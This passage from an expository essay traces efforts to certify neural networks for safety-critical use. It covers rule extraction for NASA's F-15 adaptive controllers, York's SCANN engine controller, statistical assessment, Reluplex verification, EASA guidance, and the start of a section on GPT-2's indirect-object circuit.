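The rules can also help when requirements are vague, as they often are in research projects. One such requirement was that the derivatives should change smoothly as the aircraft moves between regions. To check this, a reviewer would compare the conclusions of neighbouring rules and look for jumps, but the intervals may be too wide to show whether there is one. Between cells 2 and 3, for example, the derivative could fall by as little as 0.0006 or as much as 0.204. An engineer would have to run the network at points on both sides of the boundary to find the actual change.

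Darrah and colleagues suggest a more ambitious use of the rules: giving them to a model checker, a program that explores every state a formal description allows. The result would be a proof about the rules, which would hold for the network only if the rules and the network never differed in a way that affected the property being proved.

### Exact rules and readability

Exact rules for the regions do exist, and the geometry is simple. An input v is closer to neuron i than to neuron j when

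2(wⱼ − wᵢ) · v < |wⱼ|² − |wᵢ|²

For the centres (0,0) and (2,2), this reduces to x + y < 2. This condition replaces the faulty box and always assigns a point to the correct region.

The rules become harder to understand as the network gains neurons and inputs. For the pitching-moment network, each condition would compare a weighted sum of Mach number, altitude, angle of attack and sideslip with a constant. If the network had 15 neurons, a region could need up to 14 such conditions. Few engineers could recognise a flight condition from them. Darrah and colleagues concede that an exact description may be no more understandable than the network's own weights and parameters, and they describe a definite trade-off between accuracy and understandability.

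The group later developed a geometric algorithm whose rules agree with the trained network 100% of the time. Elsarrar describes these rules as hard for people to understand, though a computer can run them in place of a fixed network. They may still be better for certification, because an assessor does not have to read every condition if a program can use the rules to prove, for example, that no region inside the envelope has an output beyond a stated limit. The assessor would then rely on the proof and the program that checked it, and reviewers could use the boxes as a rough guide.

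A similar approach is possible for more common networks. *Causal explanations from the geometric properties*, from the University of York, covers ReLU networks, whose neurons output zero for negative sums and leave positive sums unchanged. Such a network divides its inputs into regions with flat sides and, within each region, computes each output with a single linear formula. The paper extracts rules from these regions rather than from a surrogate model, because a surrogate cannot guarantee the safety of the original network.

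### Rules for a network that keeps learning

Even exact rules describe a DCS network only at the moment of extraction. Suppose the aircraft keeps meeting conditions near (1.5,1.5) in the two-neuron example, and the second neuron moves there from (2,2). Ignoring the smaller movement of its neighbour, the boundary shifts from x + y = 2 to x + y = 1.5. The training point (1.8,0), which helped define the first box, now belongs to the second region, so the old rules are wrong even though nobody has changed the software.

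The DCS networks were meant to learn new derivatives after a failure, so rules extracted before take-off describe them only as they were before that learning began. Darrah and colleagues propose extracting rules repeatedly to track how the networks change. On the ground, this would give engineers a record of how the networks adapt to simulated failures. In flight, it would amount to monitoring, and someone would still have to show that the monitor could recognise a dangerous change and that the aircraft had a safe alternative.

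*Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* takes this run-time approach. It cites earlier work with formal methods suggesting that the data a network learns from significantly affect the system's behaviour. It also describes the lack of verification procedures as a serious barrier to wider use.

Aviation rules present a more basic obstacle. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the Federal Aviation Administration, explains that safety assurance assumes engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation. It reports that industrial plants and missiles had used adaptive systems effectively but civil aviation had not used them. A snapshot of the extracted rules could help verify a frozen network, but for one that keeps learning, the developer would also need an argument about every state that learning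 could reach.

### What the project did next

*The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems* explains that the project's second generation used a different design, in which networks directly reduced the difference between the aircraft's response and the desired one, whatever its cause, and no longer needed to estimate derivatives. The DCS rules gave quantities that an aerodynamicist could compare with known values, but a correction without an identified cause is harder to check that way.

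The verification researchers continued to work on rule extraction. Taylor and Darrah (2005), in *Rule extraction as a formal method*, argued that it belongs among the formal methods, which use logic and discrete mathematics to specify and examine software. That description fits the exact rules better than the boxes, which are not guaranteed to match the network. A book that Taylor (2006) published on verifying neural networks then included a chapter on rule extraction. *Guidance for the verification and validation of neural networks* (Pullum, Taylor and Darrah, 2007) later supplemented an established software verification standard with advice for neural networks.

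The 2004 paper also proposed a software tool, and NASA was to fund a feasibility study. Seven years later, Darrah and Taylor's *Rule Extraction to Understand Changes in an Adaptive System* still presented a practical tool as the ultimate goal. The tool would take a formal specification of a trained network, translate it into equivalent rules, and help engineers verify the network and monitor its state.

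By 2019 the emphasis had shifted to improving the networks. Elsarrar reversed the extraction procedure, starting with an expert's rules and using the centre of each rule's box as a starting neuron. On the Iris data this raised the network's average accuracy from 92.4% to 94.7%, a gain not much larger than the reported uncertainty of either figure. No botanist was available to supply rules, so Elsarrar inserted imitations of rules that the method had already extracted. The result is a hybrid network. Elsarrar based the overall process on the lifecycle that Kurd, Kelly and their colleague Jim Austin had proposed for safety-critical networks.

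## The York design for a network that could be certified

Between 2003 and 2007, Zeshan Kurd, Tim Kelly and Jim Austin at the University of York worked out what a safety case for a neural network would have to establish, then looked for a kind of network that could meet those requirements. They produced a set of safety criteria, a development lifecycle for hybrid networks, and a network design called SCANN (Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network), which they tried out on a simulated jet engine.

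### Why networks stayed in advisory roles

By the early 2000s, neural networks were used in medicine, industry and defence, but they rarely made the final decision where a mistake could do serious harm. The York group attributed this to a lack of safety arguments, since the networks often performed well. They read the international safety standard IEC 61508 as allowing neural networks in safety-critical systems only at the lowest assurance level.

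Some researchers had already tried to make networks safer by training several for the same task in different ways and combining their outputs. These ensembles made very few errors, but analysts could still examine each network only as a black box, through its inputs and outputs. Another proposal set certification requirements for the development process, including team management and the use of formal methods in coding. The York group objected that nobody had explained how such requirements made the network's behaviour safer. Even if a well-managed team writes flawless code, the network can still learn the wrong behaviour, such as braking for shadows.

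The York researchers wanted white-box arguments, which are based on the network's internal workings. The difficulty was making these arguments possible without giving up the network's ability to learn, which is the reason for using one.

### Four criteria and the faults behind them

Kurd and Kelly set out their criteria in Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing a safety case. The top goal, G1, is that the network is acceptably safe for a specified function. Four goals support it:

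| Criterion | Faults it addresses | Suggested kind of argument |
|---|---|---|
| G2: the network's input-output function is safe | A wrong weight, an unsuitable structure, a unit that activates when it should not, a missing or misplaced connection | Analysis of individual neurons and weights |
| G3: its observable behaviour is predictable and repeatable | Learning that makes a safe output hazardous, exceeds the available memory or slows the response | Limits on learning, derived from hazard analysis |
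| G4: it tolerates faulty inputs | An input outside the valid range | Detection and suppression of such inputs |
| G5: it produces no hazardous outputs | Any internal fault, judged by its effect on the output | Output monitors or limits |

In G3, "repeatable" means that new training will not make a previously valid output invalid. The developer must show this because networks that go on learning can forget what they learned earlier. G4 is optional in the 2003 version because some applications can guarantee sound inputs.

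The group later revised G2 to require a "safely" mapped function instead of a "correctly" mapped one. The revised goal is easier to meet, since a network can make errors that only waste fuel. The change also makes G2 depend on the hazard analysis, because someone must work out an error's consequences before counting it as harmless.

Kurd and Kelly hold that black-box analysis cannot satisfy G2. Their example is sensitivity analysis, in which an analyst varies the inputs and watches how the outputs change. Developers who cannot see inside the network must rely on an overall error rate from a test set, which makes it hard to identify particular hazards or explain particular outputs. The seven-input unit discussed earlier supports their view, since a test sample could easily miss the few input combinations on which the unit departed from its rule.

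The monitors suggested for G5 also cannot replace G2. Suppose a controller sets the angle of an engine's inlet guide vanes, which direct air into the compressor, and each angle from 0 to 30 degrees is permissible at one speed or another. A monitor that checks only this range will accept 20 degrees at every speed, including those at which that angle is dangerous.

Even so, the group's division between black-box and white-box methods does not quite match the division between testing and analysis. Exhaustive testing and Thrun's narrowing of activation ranges can both establish a result for every case without anyone understanding what the neurons do. G2 requires a conclusion about all the declared inputs, and a readable network is one way to reach it.

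### A lifecycle shaped like a W

The York group drew their lifecycle as a letter W, with engineers working with rules at the top and the network training at the bottom. Each downward stroke represents translating rules into a network, and each upward stroke represents extracting rules from it, so development passes through training twice.

The York design process begins with deliberately incomplete requirements. Domain experts write down what they know as rules, such as "if the shaft speed is high, open the guide vanes". Safety engineers list the hazards of the whole system, then examine how each rule could contribute to one. They may add a rule to prevent a specific hazard, or ask for training data that concentrates on a critical rule.

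Software then turns the rules into a network, as KBANN did. In the next stage, called dynamic learning, training can change the weights and add neurons, which represent new rules. Between rounds of training, the engineers extract the current rules and check them for hazards. If they find a hazard, they correct the rules by hand or design further training data. They repeat this cycle until the network performs well enough.

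The experts revise the extracted rules, and a second hazard analysis covers how those rules might change. For a KBANN-type network, the engineers ask what would happen if learning added, removed or inverted a condition. For a fuzzy network, they ask how far each number could safely move. They build the answers into the network as limits when they re-insert the rules. The last stage, static learning, adjusts values within those limits and cannot alter the structure. The group argued that static learning could therefore continue in service. Engineers could extract the rules again at any time to see how the network had adapted.

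In the York lifecycle, the second insertion strengthens the safety argument because the revised rules then define the network that goes into service. Extracted rules can differ from the network they came from, as Towell and Shavlik's did, and an assessor who has to accept that network cannot ignore the difference. If re-insertion completely replaces the trained weights, an extraction error reduces performance somewhat but leaves no hidden difference between the rules and the new network. Only static learning can then create such a difference, so the safety argument depends heavily on the limits on that learning.

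### What "partial but safe" means

It may be impossible to show that a network has learned all of the desired function. The York group proposed certifying such a network on a "partial-but-safe" basis if the developer had identified and dealt with all the hazards of the part it did perform.

"Partial" here describes the network's competence. If a network contains three rules and the assessor has all three, the explanation is complete, even if an expert would need thirty rules to do the job properly.

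How useful this is depends on what the system does when no rule applies. A diagnostic aid can refer the patient to a doctor, but an engine controller has to supply a fuel flow at every moment, so producing no output is a failure. A partial controller needs a safe default or a second controller to take over, which the developer must also justify. The group suggested that for controllers of this kind, which compute a continuous output from continuous inputs, developers could instead provide assurance of a complete function. SCANN was their design for doing so.

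### How SCANN ties its rules to its parameters

SCANN is a constrained version of an existing design, the fuzzy self-organising map. In a fuzzy rule, a condition can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. For example, "the shaft speed is high" might be fully true at 90% of maximum speed, half true at 80% and false at 70%. Each neuron stores one rule, and its parameters specify where each condition is fully true, how quickly its degree of truth falls on either side, and what the output should be.

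In a simple version, the network's output is an average of the rules' conclusions, weighted by how far each rule applies:

output = (m₁a₁ + m₂a₂ + … + mₙaₙ) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

where mᵢ is the degree to which rule i's conditions hold and aᵢ is its conclusion.

Take two rules for the guide vanes, with invented numbers. At medium speed (centred on 70%) the angle should be 20 degrees, and at high speed (centred on 90%) it should be 5 degrees. Each condition fades steadily to zero at the other's centre. At 85% speed, "medium" is true to degree 0.25 and "high" to degree 0.75, so the angle is

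(0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 5) / (0.25 + 0.75) = 8.75 degrees

Suppose the hazard analysis allows learning to move the first conclusion between 18 and 22 degrees and the second between 4 and 6, with the conditions fixed. An average cannot fall outside the range of the values it combines, so between 70% and 90% speed the angle will always lie between 4 and 22 degrees, whatever data the network learns from. At 85% speed it will lie between 7.5 and 10 degrees. The steepest possible change is (22 − 4)/20, or 0.9 degrees for each percentage point of speed.

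Unlike any argument available for the F-15's learning networks, this one covers every input in the range and every state that learning could reach, so nobody has to extract the rules again after each adjustment to know that the limits still hold.

The constraints also prevent particular failures. If two neighbouring conditions did not overlap, no rule might apply at some speed, and the formula would then divide by zero. Requiring an overlap prevents this and, with conditions that fade steadily, avoids a jump in the output between the two rules. Limits on the conclusions stop the output from going too high or too low. If learning could also move the centres of the conditions, the centres would need limits too. Otherwise "high speed" could drift down to 75% while the rule kept its wording, which would mislead an engineer reading it.

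In *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in ‘Intelligent’ Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues call such constraints functional safety barriers, which allow an action only when defined preconditions hold. In the example, a barrier would block a learning step that raised the first conclusion to 23 degrees.

In *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, Kurd and Kelly (2007) conclude that the design allows "certified learning" in highly critical roles. "Certifiable" would be more accurate, because an assessor could accept the mathematics as evidence but none had yet done so.

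### The gas-turbine study

The group chose jet engine control as a practical test. In a gas turbine, a compressor squeezes incoming air, fuel burns in it, and the hot gas drives a turbine and leaves through a nozzle, producing thrust. One major hazard is surge, in which violent pulsations in the airflow cause a loss of thrust or destroy the engine. Controllers reduce the risk by adjusting the fuel flow, the guide vanes and the nozzle area, but the best settings change as the engine wears.

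In *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd and Kelly (2005) took a SCANN controller through the whole lifecycle and ran it in a computer model of an engine. They report that the controller could adapt to engine degradation and was more cost-efficient than conventional approaches. The study also showed how the safety work would fit around the development work, which the lifecycle diagram alone could not show.

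The simulation is better evidence of the controller's usefulness than of its safety. The design guarantees that the controller's output stays within its limits, if the programmers have implemented it correctly. But the simulation can show whether those limits prevent surge in a real engine only as far as its engine model is accurate.

Kurd and colleagues later identified a more basic problem, which is that SCANN's limits stay fixed while it learns, so an unexpected change in the engine or its surroundings can immediately make them invalid. Their example is an aircraft that needs maximum thrust to avoid a collision. A controller that kept to the normal limits would protect the engine, but the aircraft might not avoid the collision. The objectives for normal operation include a turbine blade temperature of 813°C and surge margins of 6.6%, which measure the distance from instability. For collision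 avoidance, they raise the temperature to 1,730°C and lower the margins to 1%.

They also concede that it is impractical for safety engineers to work out such limits when a controller has several inputs. The likely reason is that the number of rules grows quickly with the number of inputs. If each input has five fuzzy conditions and the rules must cover every combination, one input requires five rules, two require 25 and six require 15,625. Someone would have to justify how far learning could change each rule. Engineers also cannot treat the controllers separately, because a safe limit on fuel flow may depend on the position of the vanes and the nozzle.

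Their answer was a framework that would revise the limits during flight. It would rank the current risks, search for new controller settings, and test each proposal on a detailed model of the engine before using it. The team demonstrated the test on a simulated Rolls-Royce engine with worn parts and actuator faults, and acknowledged that much work remained. An assessor would now have to trust the engine model, the sensors that feed it, the search program, and the switch from one controller to the next, which could itself cause a spike in the output. Much less of the safety argument would depend on the controller's rules, even though they would be as readable as before.

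The framework is also limited to conditions that analysts can foresee. Kurd and colleagues distinguish unexpected conditions from unknown ones. Overheated turbine blades are unexpected in a well-maintained engine, but an analyst can foresee them. The safety argument requires a list of hazards meant to be complete, and reading a network's rules cannot add a hazard that nobody has thought of.

### Where reading the rules is enough

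The central argument is sound for SCANN itself, because SCANN's rules consist of the numbers the network uses to calculate its output. An explanation that includes all the rules and the formula that combines them has perfect fidelity. It is also faithful, because those rules produce the output and the explanation omits nothing inside the network that could change the result.

A reader still has to consider the rules together. At 85% speed, the vane angle comes from blending two rules, so neither gives it alone. This is easy to follow with one input, where the two-rule example is just a straight line between two entries in a table. With six inputs, dozens of rules may each contribute a little, and an engineer who reads them one at a time could miss a hazardous combination. A program could calculate the worst case, but the assessor would then be relying more on a proof about the rules than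 on being able to read them.

The likeness to a table also explains why the design is easy to trust but hard to extend. Engineers know what shaft speed and temperature mean, so they can understand a rule about them. The brightness of one pixel means almost nothing by itself, so a fuzzy rule covering 10,000 pixels would be unreadable even though it described the network exactly. To recognise a pedestrian, a network has to build its own intermediate features, and experts cannot write those down in advance as they can a schedule for guide vanes.

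Kurd and Kelly recognised from the start that they might have to restrict a network's performance to argue for its safety. Some interpretability researchers have since accepted a similar trade-off by training sparse transformers, language models with most of their connections removed to make them easier to understand.

The York papers report no certified use of SCANN. The engine work remained in simulation, and later writing on safety-critical systems suggests that the general problem persisted. Hessami and Sutherland (2019), in *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems*, wrote that proving neural networks acceptably safe in safety-critical roles was "considered impossible" at the time, partly because it was difficult to show how a network reaches its conclusions. That was too sweeping for a small constrained controller like SCANN, but few developers were building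 those. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, still called it an open question how engineers could verify and validate machine-learning components in safety-critical applications. Brown (2025), in *Safe Integration of Machine Learning in Aircraft Platforms*, expected regulatory approval to be "a formidable task" for any applicant in aviation, the industry for which the York group had designed its engine controller.

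## Why rule extraction stalled and what regulators adopted instead

Research on rule extraction was already in decline when the York group ran its engine study. El Mekkaoui and colleagues collected 89 papers on extracting rules from feedforward networks, in which signals run from input to output without loops. The first paper dates from 1988, and many followed in the 1990s. The number of papers then fell, but it rose again in recent years because of new interest in interpretability.

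In a 1999 working paper, *Rule Extraction: Where Do We Go from Here?*, Craven and Shavlik wrote that nearly a decade of active research on rule extraction had made less impact than it should have. Diederich, Tickle and Geva reported in *Quo Vadis?* (2010) that data-mining software still generally did not include rule extraction and that a commercial breakthrough might be some time away.

The decline is better documented than its causes. El Mekkaoui and colleagues suggest that researchers had "possibly" lost interest in neural networks in general. Diederich, Tickle and Geva point to poor evaluation techniques and a lack of larger benchmark datasets. Other well-documented problems include computational hardness, unreadable rule sets, methods tied to one kind of network, inputs without names and unfavorable standards. The claim that these problems caused the decline is an inference, and it is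 more convincing for some than for others.

### The cost of finding and checking rules

The best-known theoretical obstacle is a 1996 result by Golea. As Zhou summarises it, extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases, and so is learning rules directly from the data. The known exact methods for NP-hard problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists doubt that any method can solve every instance quickly.

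NP-hardness is a worst-case result. A particular network may still have short, exact rules, and fast methods may still find approximate ones. Exact rule lists are also possible if they can be very long, like those of *NN2Rules*, and designers can keep a network readable from the start, as with SCANN. Hardness is also a weak explanation for the field's decline. Learning rules directly from data is NP-hard too, yet programs that use heuristics to grow decision trees from data became standard tools.

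Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler show why rule extraction is slow in *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*. The simplest exact method runs the network on every possible input and writes down a rule for each result. This takes 1,048,576 runs for a network with 20 yes-or-no inputs, and would take about 2 × 10³⁴ for Towell and Shavlik's promoter network, which has four possible nucleotides at each of 57 positions.

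They also describe a better method for networks in which switching an input on can never switch an output off. It tries the smallest combinations of inputs first and adds a rule only if no existing rule covers the case. For the earlier seven-input unit, it would produce six rules, one for each pair of large inputs and one for each large input together with all four small ones. Lehmann and colleagues prove that such a network has exactly one non-redundant rule set. The running time is still exponential, but engineers can reduce it by capping the number of conditions in a rule, provided they know in advance that no rule exceeds the cap. With a cap of four conditions, they would miss the three five-condition rules, which describe exactly the cases that the short rule got wrong.

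If rules can contain "not", one network can have several irreducible rule sets. Suppose a unit switches on whenever its inputs A, B and C are not all equal. One exact rule set is "A and not B", "B and not C", and "C and not A". Another is "B and not A", "C and not B", and "A and not C". No rule can be dropped from either set. Two engineers could therefore give an assessor different rules for the same unit and both be right, so perfect fidelity does not show that the rules describe the steps the network takes.

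Checking whether an extracted rule holds is also hard. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proves that the problem is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. A correct rule may therefore have no short proof, although a single counterexample is enough to refute an incorrect one.

Wurm's argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "A or B or not C". The network has one input for each letter and one node for each clause. Its output reaches 1 only if every clause node reaches 1, which is possible only if the puzzle has a solution. The rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" is correct exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a method that checked every rule quickly would also settle every such puzzle quickly.

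The same classification applies to rules that describe boxes, rules with slanted boundaries and M-of-N rules, so replacing the F-15 project's boxes with exact slanted regions would not move the checking problem into a harder class. Wurm also considers whether a set of rules contradicts itself and whether it determines an output for every input. For ReLU networks, answering these questions is at least as hard as checking one rule.

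Most researchers measured the agreement of extracted rules on a sample but did not verify them. Wurm knew of no earlier attempt at verification, overlooking Thrun, whose method of narrowing activation ranges included such a check. Wurm avoids the words "fidelity" and "completeness" because other authors often use them for agreement with the training data instead of with the network.

### Unreadable rules and nameless inputs

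An exact rule set does not help a human reviewer who cannot follow it. Lehmann and colleagues say the rules from the simplest exact method are typically as hard to understand as the network itself, and the F-15 researchers had met the same trade-off with their exact regions. Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, sees the same weakness in large rule sets extracted from networks as in expert systems, which are programs that reason with hand-written rules. These programs could list every rule they had applied, but the list explained very little when the rule base was badly organised, with perhaps hundreds of conditions per rule.

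The problem gets worse when the parts of the network have no agreed meaning. Decompositional methods assume that each hidden unit acts as a yes-or-no variable and stands for a recognisable concept. The units in a KBANN network at least start out that way. El Mekkaoui and colleagues object that other networks spread each concept over many units and use each unit for many concepts, so rules may need to refer to patterns across groups of units.

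With images, the inputs have no agreed meaning either. As with SCANN's fuzzy rules, an engineer would learn almost nothing from a condition on a single pixel, and what the pixel shows changes whenever the camera turns. One method in El Mekkaoui and colleagues' review writes rules about features the network has learned instead of pixels, but someone must then establish what those features detect, which was the original problem.

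Many extraction algorithms also required a particular network design or training procedure, and most of those in the review were intended for networks with at most three hidden layers. Thrun had proposed that a method for large networks should work on any architecture, make no demands on training, produce correct rules, and express them compactly. In practice these goals conflict. TREPAN, for instance, works with any architecture and training procedure but cannot guarantee correct rules.

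El Mekkaoui and colleagues conclude that surrogates fitted to a network's outputs are the most suitable option for deep networks, though they acknowledge that surrogates are approximations. This is discouraging for certification, because the methods that scale best are the least useful to an assessor who needs a conclusion about every input.

### Standards and competing methods

Safety standards gave developers little reason to produce rules as evidence. IEC 61508 lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" among its software techniques and does not recommend it for the top three of its four assurance levels. The entry concerns software that reacts to faults during operation, and it does not name neural networks. Developers may still use a technique that is not recommended if they give a detailed rationale, but few companies would choose to begin a certification project by arguing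 against the standard's advice.

This can explain why safety research on rule extraction had few customers, but not a decline across the whole field, because much of the research was on data mining and scientific discovery, where no certification standard applied.

Competition from other learning methods fits the timing better. Zhou points out that if a network is less accurate than another technique on a problem, people should use the other technique. Anyone who wanted accurate, readable rules could therefore pursue them without neural networks, and by the end of the 1990s researchers were still asking when extraction would beat growing a decision tree from the data.

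Some researchers moved to support vector machines, which classify an input by its position relative to a boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Diederich's 2008 book extended the aims of rule extraction to these machines because they also lacked explanations. When neural networks became popular again, they were much deeper than the ones most extraction algorithms had been written for.

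The change of fashion probably best explains why fewer papers were published. But rules had failed as certification evidence while researchers were still working on them, and the more important reasons were that readable rules contained errors and exact rules were hard to read. Diederich, who supported the approach, acknowledged in 2008 that extraction algorithms did not prove that a system met its specification. He called extraction "half-way" to verification because it gave engineers rules to compare with the specification.

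### Assessment by statistics

In 1997, a group at Aston University and Lloyd's Register, a company that assesses the safety of ships and industrial systems, proposed assessing neural networks without trying to explain them. Nabney, Paven and colleagues set out the proposal in *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*.

They observed that only a network's weights are specific to its application, since the same program could train and run a network for a different task. Because people can interpret weights much less precisely than source code, the group concluded that assessment is "necessarily statistical in nature". They thought this might even be an advantage, because safety cases usually set limits on the probability of failure.

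They compare the training program to a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, and the trained weights to those instructions. An assessor can examine the training program by conventional methods, and it is small and simple compared with real compilers. But the assessor still has no equivalent of source code, in which somebody has written down what the program should do, because a training program starts from data.

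Nabney and colleagues treat the data as part of the program and want developers to control it as strictly as other project documents. Their guidelines require an assessor to check both that the developer followed a planned process and that the finished network passed its tests and met its specification. They consider neither check sufficient alone. They also want developers to train the network several times from different random starting points, since a single run can settle on a poor solution, and to record the random numbers so that others can repeat the experiments.

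The guidelines also address inputs unlike the training data, on which a network is usually less reliable. Nabney and colleagues want safety-critical systems to measure how unusual each input is during operation, so that operators know when to distrust the output. They also recommend error bars, ranges of likely values around each prediction that should widen where training data are scarce.

The group tried out the guidelines on two applications:

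| | Sleep monitor | Engine management |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Score wakefulness every second from brain signals | Replace interpolation between entries in tables of engine settings |
| Stage | In use as a diagnostic aid | Early prototype |
| Good practice | Thorough testing, repeatable experiments | Thorough study of error bars |
| Specification | Performance targets set only at the end | Requirements incomplete and not ranked |
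| Documentation | User reviews not recorded | Early findings scattered through notebooks |
| Technical gaps | Error bars unreliable on new data, no check for unusual inputs | Assumption about noise in the data never tested |

The sleep monitor, Questar, analysed a night's recording in ten seconds, compared with about an hour by hand. But it tended to classify unfamiliar data as wakefulness, and nobody had examined how a different type of recorder would affect it. Its developers had not asked clinicians how serious each kind of error would be. An assessor can discover these problems without understanding any of the model's weights, and they matter more to a patient than a tidy set of rules would.

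Nabney and colleagues concluded that an assessor could validate a well-developed network about as effectively as conventional software. Two cases are weak support for that conclusion, particularly because Aston was itself developing the engine application. The group also excluded networks that control a system in a closed loop, such as the York engine controller, and left assurance levels to later work.

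The more serious limit is the amount of testing that a statistical argument needs. Questar's developers compared it with expert scoring on 7,200 test samples. If Questar had made no errors and the samples had been independent, the result would have supported, with 95% confidence, an error rate below about 1 in 2,400. Samples from the same sleeper are not independent, so the actual bound would be weaker. That may be adequate for a diagnostic aid whose output a doctor reviews, but it falls far short of the one failure in a billion hours required for critical aircraft functions.

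Networks entered other safety-related products in this period. In a 2001 review for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, *Industrial Use of Safety-Related Artificial Neural Networks*, Lisboa found them in routine use in cancer screening and in fire detection for office buildings. Some of the medical products had US regulatory approval. Developers could evidently get a network accepted for some uses without solving the problem of explanation.

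### Proofs about the network itself

Nabney and colleagues concluded too quickly that networks must be assessed statistically because their weights can't be interpreted. With Thrun's method, an analyst could already prove properties of a network without interpreting its weights. Later verification tools do this for larger networks, also without a surrogate model.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers trained 45 small networks to approximate a table of manoeuvres that was too large to use conveniently on board. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. In 2017 Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a program that can check statements about such networks, for instance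 that a network will never choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching.

The method uses the flat-sided regions into which a ReLU network divides its input space. Within each region, every output is a linear function of the input. Each region corresponds to one pattern of which neurons are on and which are off (outputting zero). For any one pattern, standard methods can quickly check whether some input produces that pattern and breaks the rule.

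A very small network can illustrate the procedure. It has one input, x, between 0 and 3, and its output is

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

The rule to check is that the output never exceeds 1. An analyst could first work with ranges, as Thrun did. The first term lies between 0 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, so the difference lies between −2 and 3. This range is too wide to prove the rule because the calculation ignores that both terms depend on the same x. The analyst then considers two cases. When x is at most 1, the second neuron is off and the output is x, which is at most 1. When x is greater than 1, both neurons are on and the output is x − (x − 1), which is exactly 1, so the rule holds for every input in the range.

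A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many for a program to try them all. Verification tools use ranges to show that many neurons can be in only one state, and consider both states of the others only when necessary. This makes some useful cases manageable, though the worst-case hardness that Wurm describes remains. Reluplex proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks and found inputs that violated others. An assessor can confirm a violation by running the network once on the input the tool supplies.

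Such a proof has two advantages over an extracted rule set. It applies directly to the network that will fly, so there is no question of fidelity, and it covers every input within the stated limits. The assessor still has to trust that the verification program is correct and that the mathematical result holds on the hardware. Wurm's results, for example, assume exact arithmetic, while an aircraft's computer rounds its numbers.

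The main limitation is writing the specification. Engineers can define "close, directly ahead and approaching" as ranges of distance, angle and speed, but they cannot define "a pedestrian is on the road" as ranges of pixel values. For image networks, they often prove something narrower, such as that small changes to the pixels of a particular picture will not change its classification. If the network misclassified the original picture, the proof shows only that it will make the same mistake on the altered versions. An account of what the network detects could still help here by connecting the pixels to the concepts in the safety claim.

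### Explanation in European aviation guidance

European aviation guidance draws on both testing and analysis, and gives explanation a supporting role. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). The paper covers systems that assist people or work in teams with them, and leaves more advanced automation to a later issue. It is an early basis for formal rules, and following it does not guarantee approval.

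EASA's central concept is learning assurance, the planned work a developer does to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, handle new inputs, and tolerate disturbances. Learning assurance continues the approach of Nabney and colleagues in much more detail, with evidence about the data, the training and the finished network.

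EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It covers explanations for people using the system in service, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, in the chapter on human factors. It covers explanations for engineers, certification staff and accident investigators under "development and post-ops" explainability, next to learning assurance. This part takes up about eight pages, compared with 38 for learning assurance.

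For this second group, a developer has to identify who needs an explanation, state why each of them needs it, and document the methods that will provide it. The same part of the guidance covers practical measures such as reporting the system's confidence in an output, checking that inputs stay within declared limits, and recording data for investigators. Several of these measures would have addressed the gaps in the sleep monitor, and none requires a complete account of the network's internal workings.

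Explanation can therefore support a case for approval in this framework, for instance by helping an engineer find the cause of an unexpected output. But to meet the learning assurance requirements, a developer who presented a circuit or a set of extracted rules would still have to show that the data were suitable and that the network performed well and remained stable.

Under the guidance, EASA also expects, for now, to limit approval of learned components at the two strictest assurance levels for aircraft equipment, A and B, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. Engine and flight controllers often fall under these levels, so the limit affects the applications for which the York and F-15 researchers wanted rules. EASA intends to revisit the limit as experience grows.

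Formal rules and an industry standard are meant to follow. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on NPA 2025-07, a regulatory proposal on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation. The concept paper also relies on a joint working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE International, in the United States, for accepted ways of meeting its objectives. The group's development standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, had a target date of June 2026.

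EASA reports that the demands of aviation safety are pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based AI, an older approach in which people write down at least part of the system's knowledge. The agency's longer-term plans include combining such knowledge with machine learning, much like the hybrid networks of the 1990s, but the objectives in the 2024 paper apply only to machine learning.

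## The circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2

The designers of KBANN and SCANN knew what nearly every unit stood for before training began. Nobody assigns such roles to the parts of a language model, so researchers have to infer them from experiments. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) inferred the roles behind one skill of GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The circuit they described contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count the paper among the studies that extended circuit research to language models. Wang and colleagues also proposed formal tests for circuits and reported where their own circuit failed them.

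### The task and the heads

The model's task is to continue an unfinished sentence, like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. A logit is the raw score the model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" in this example. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

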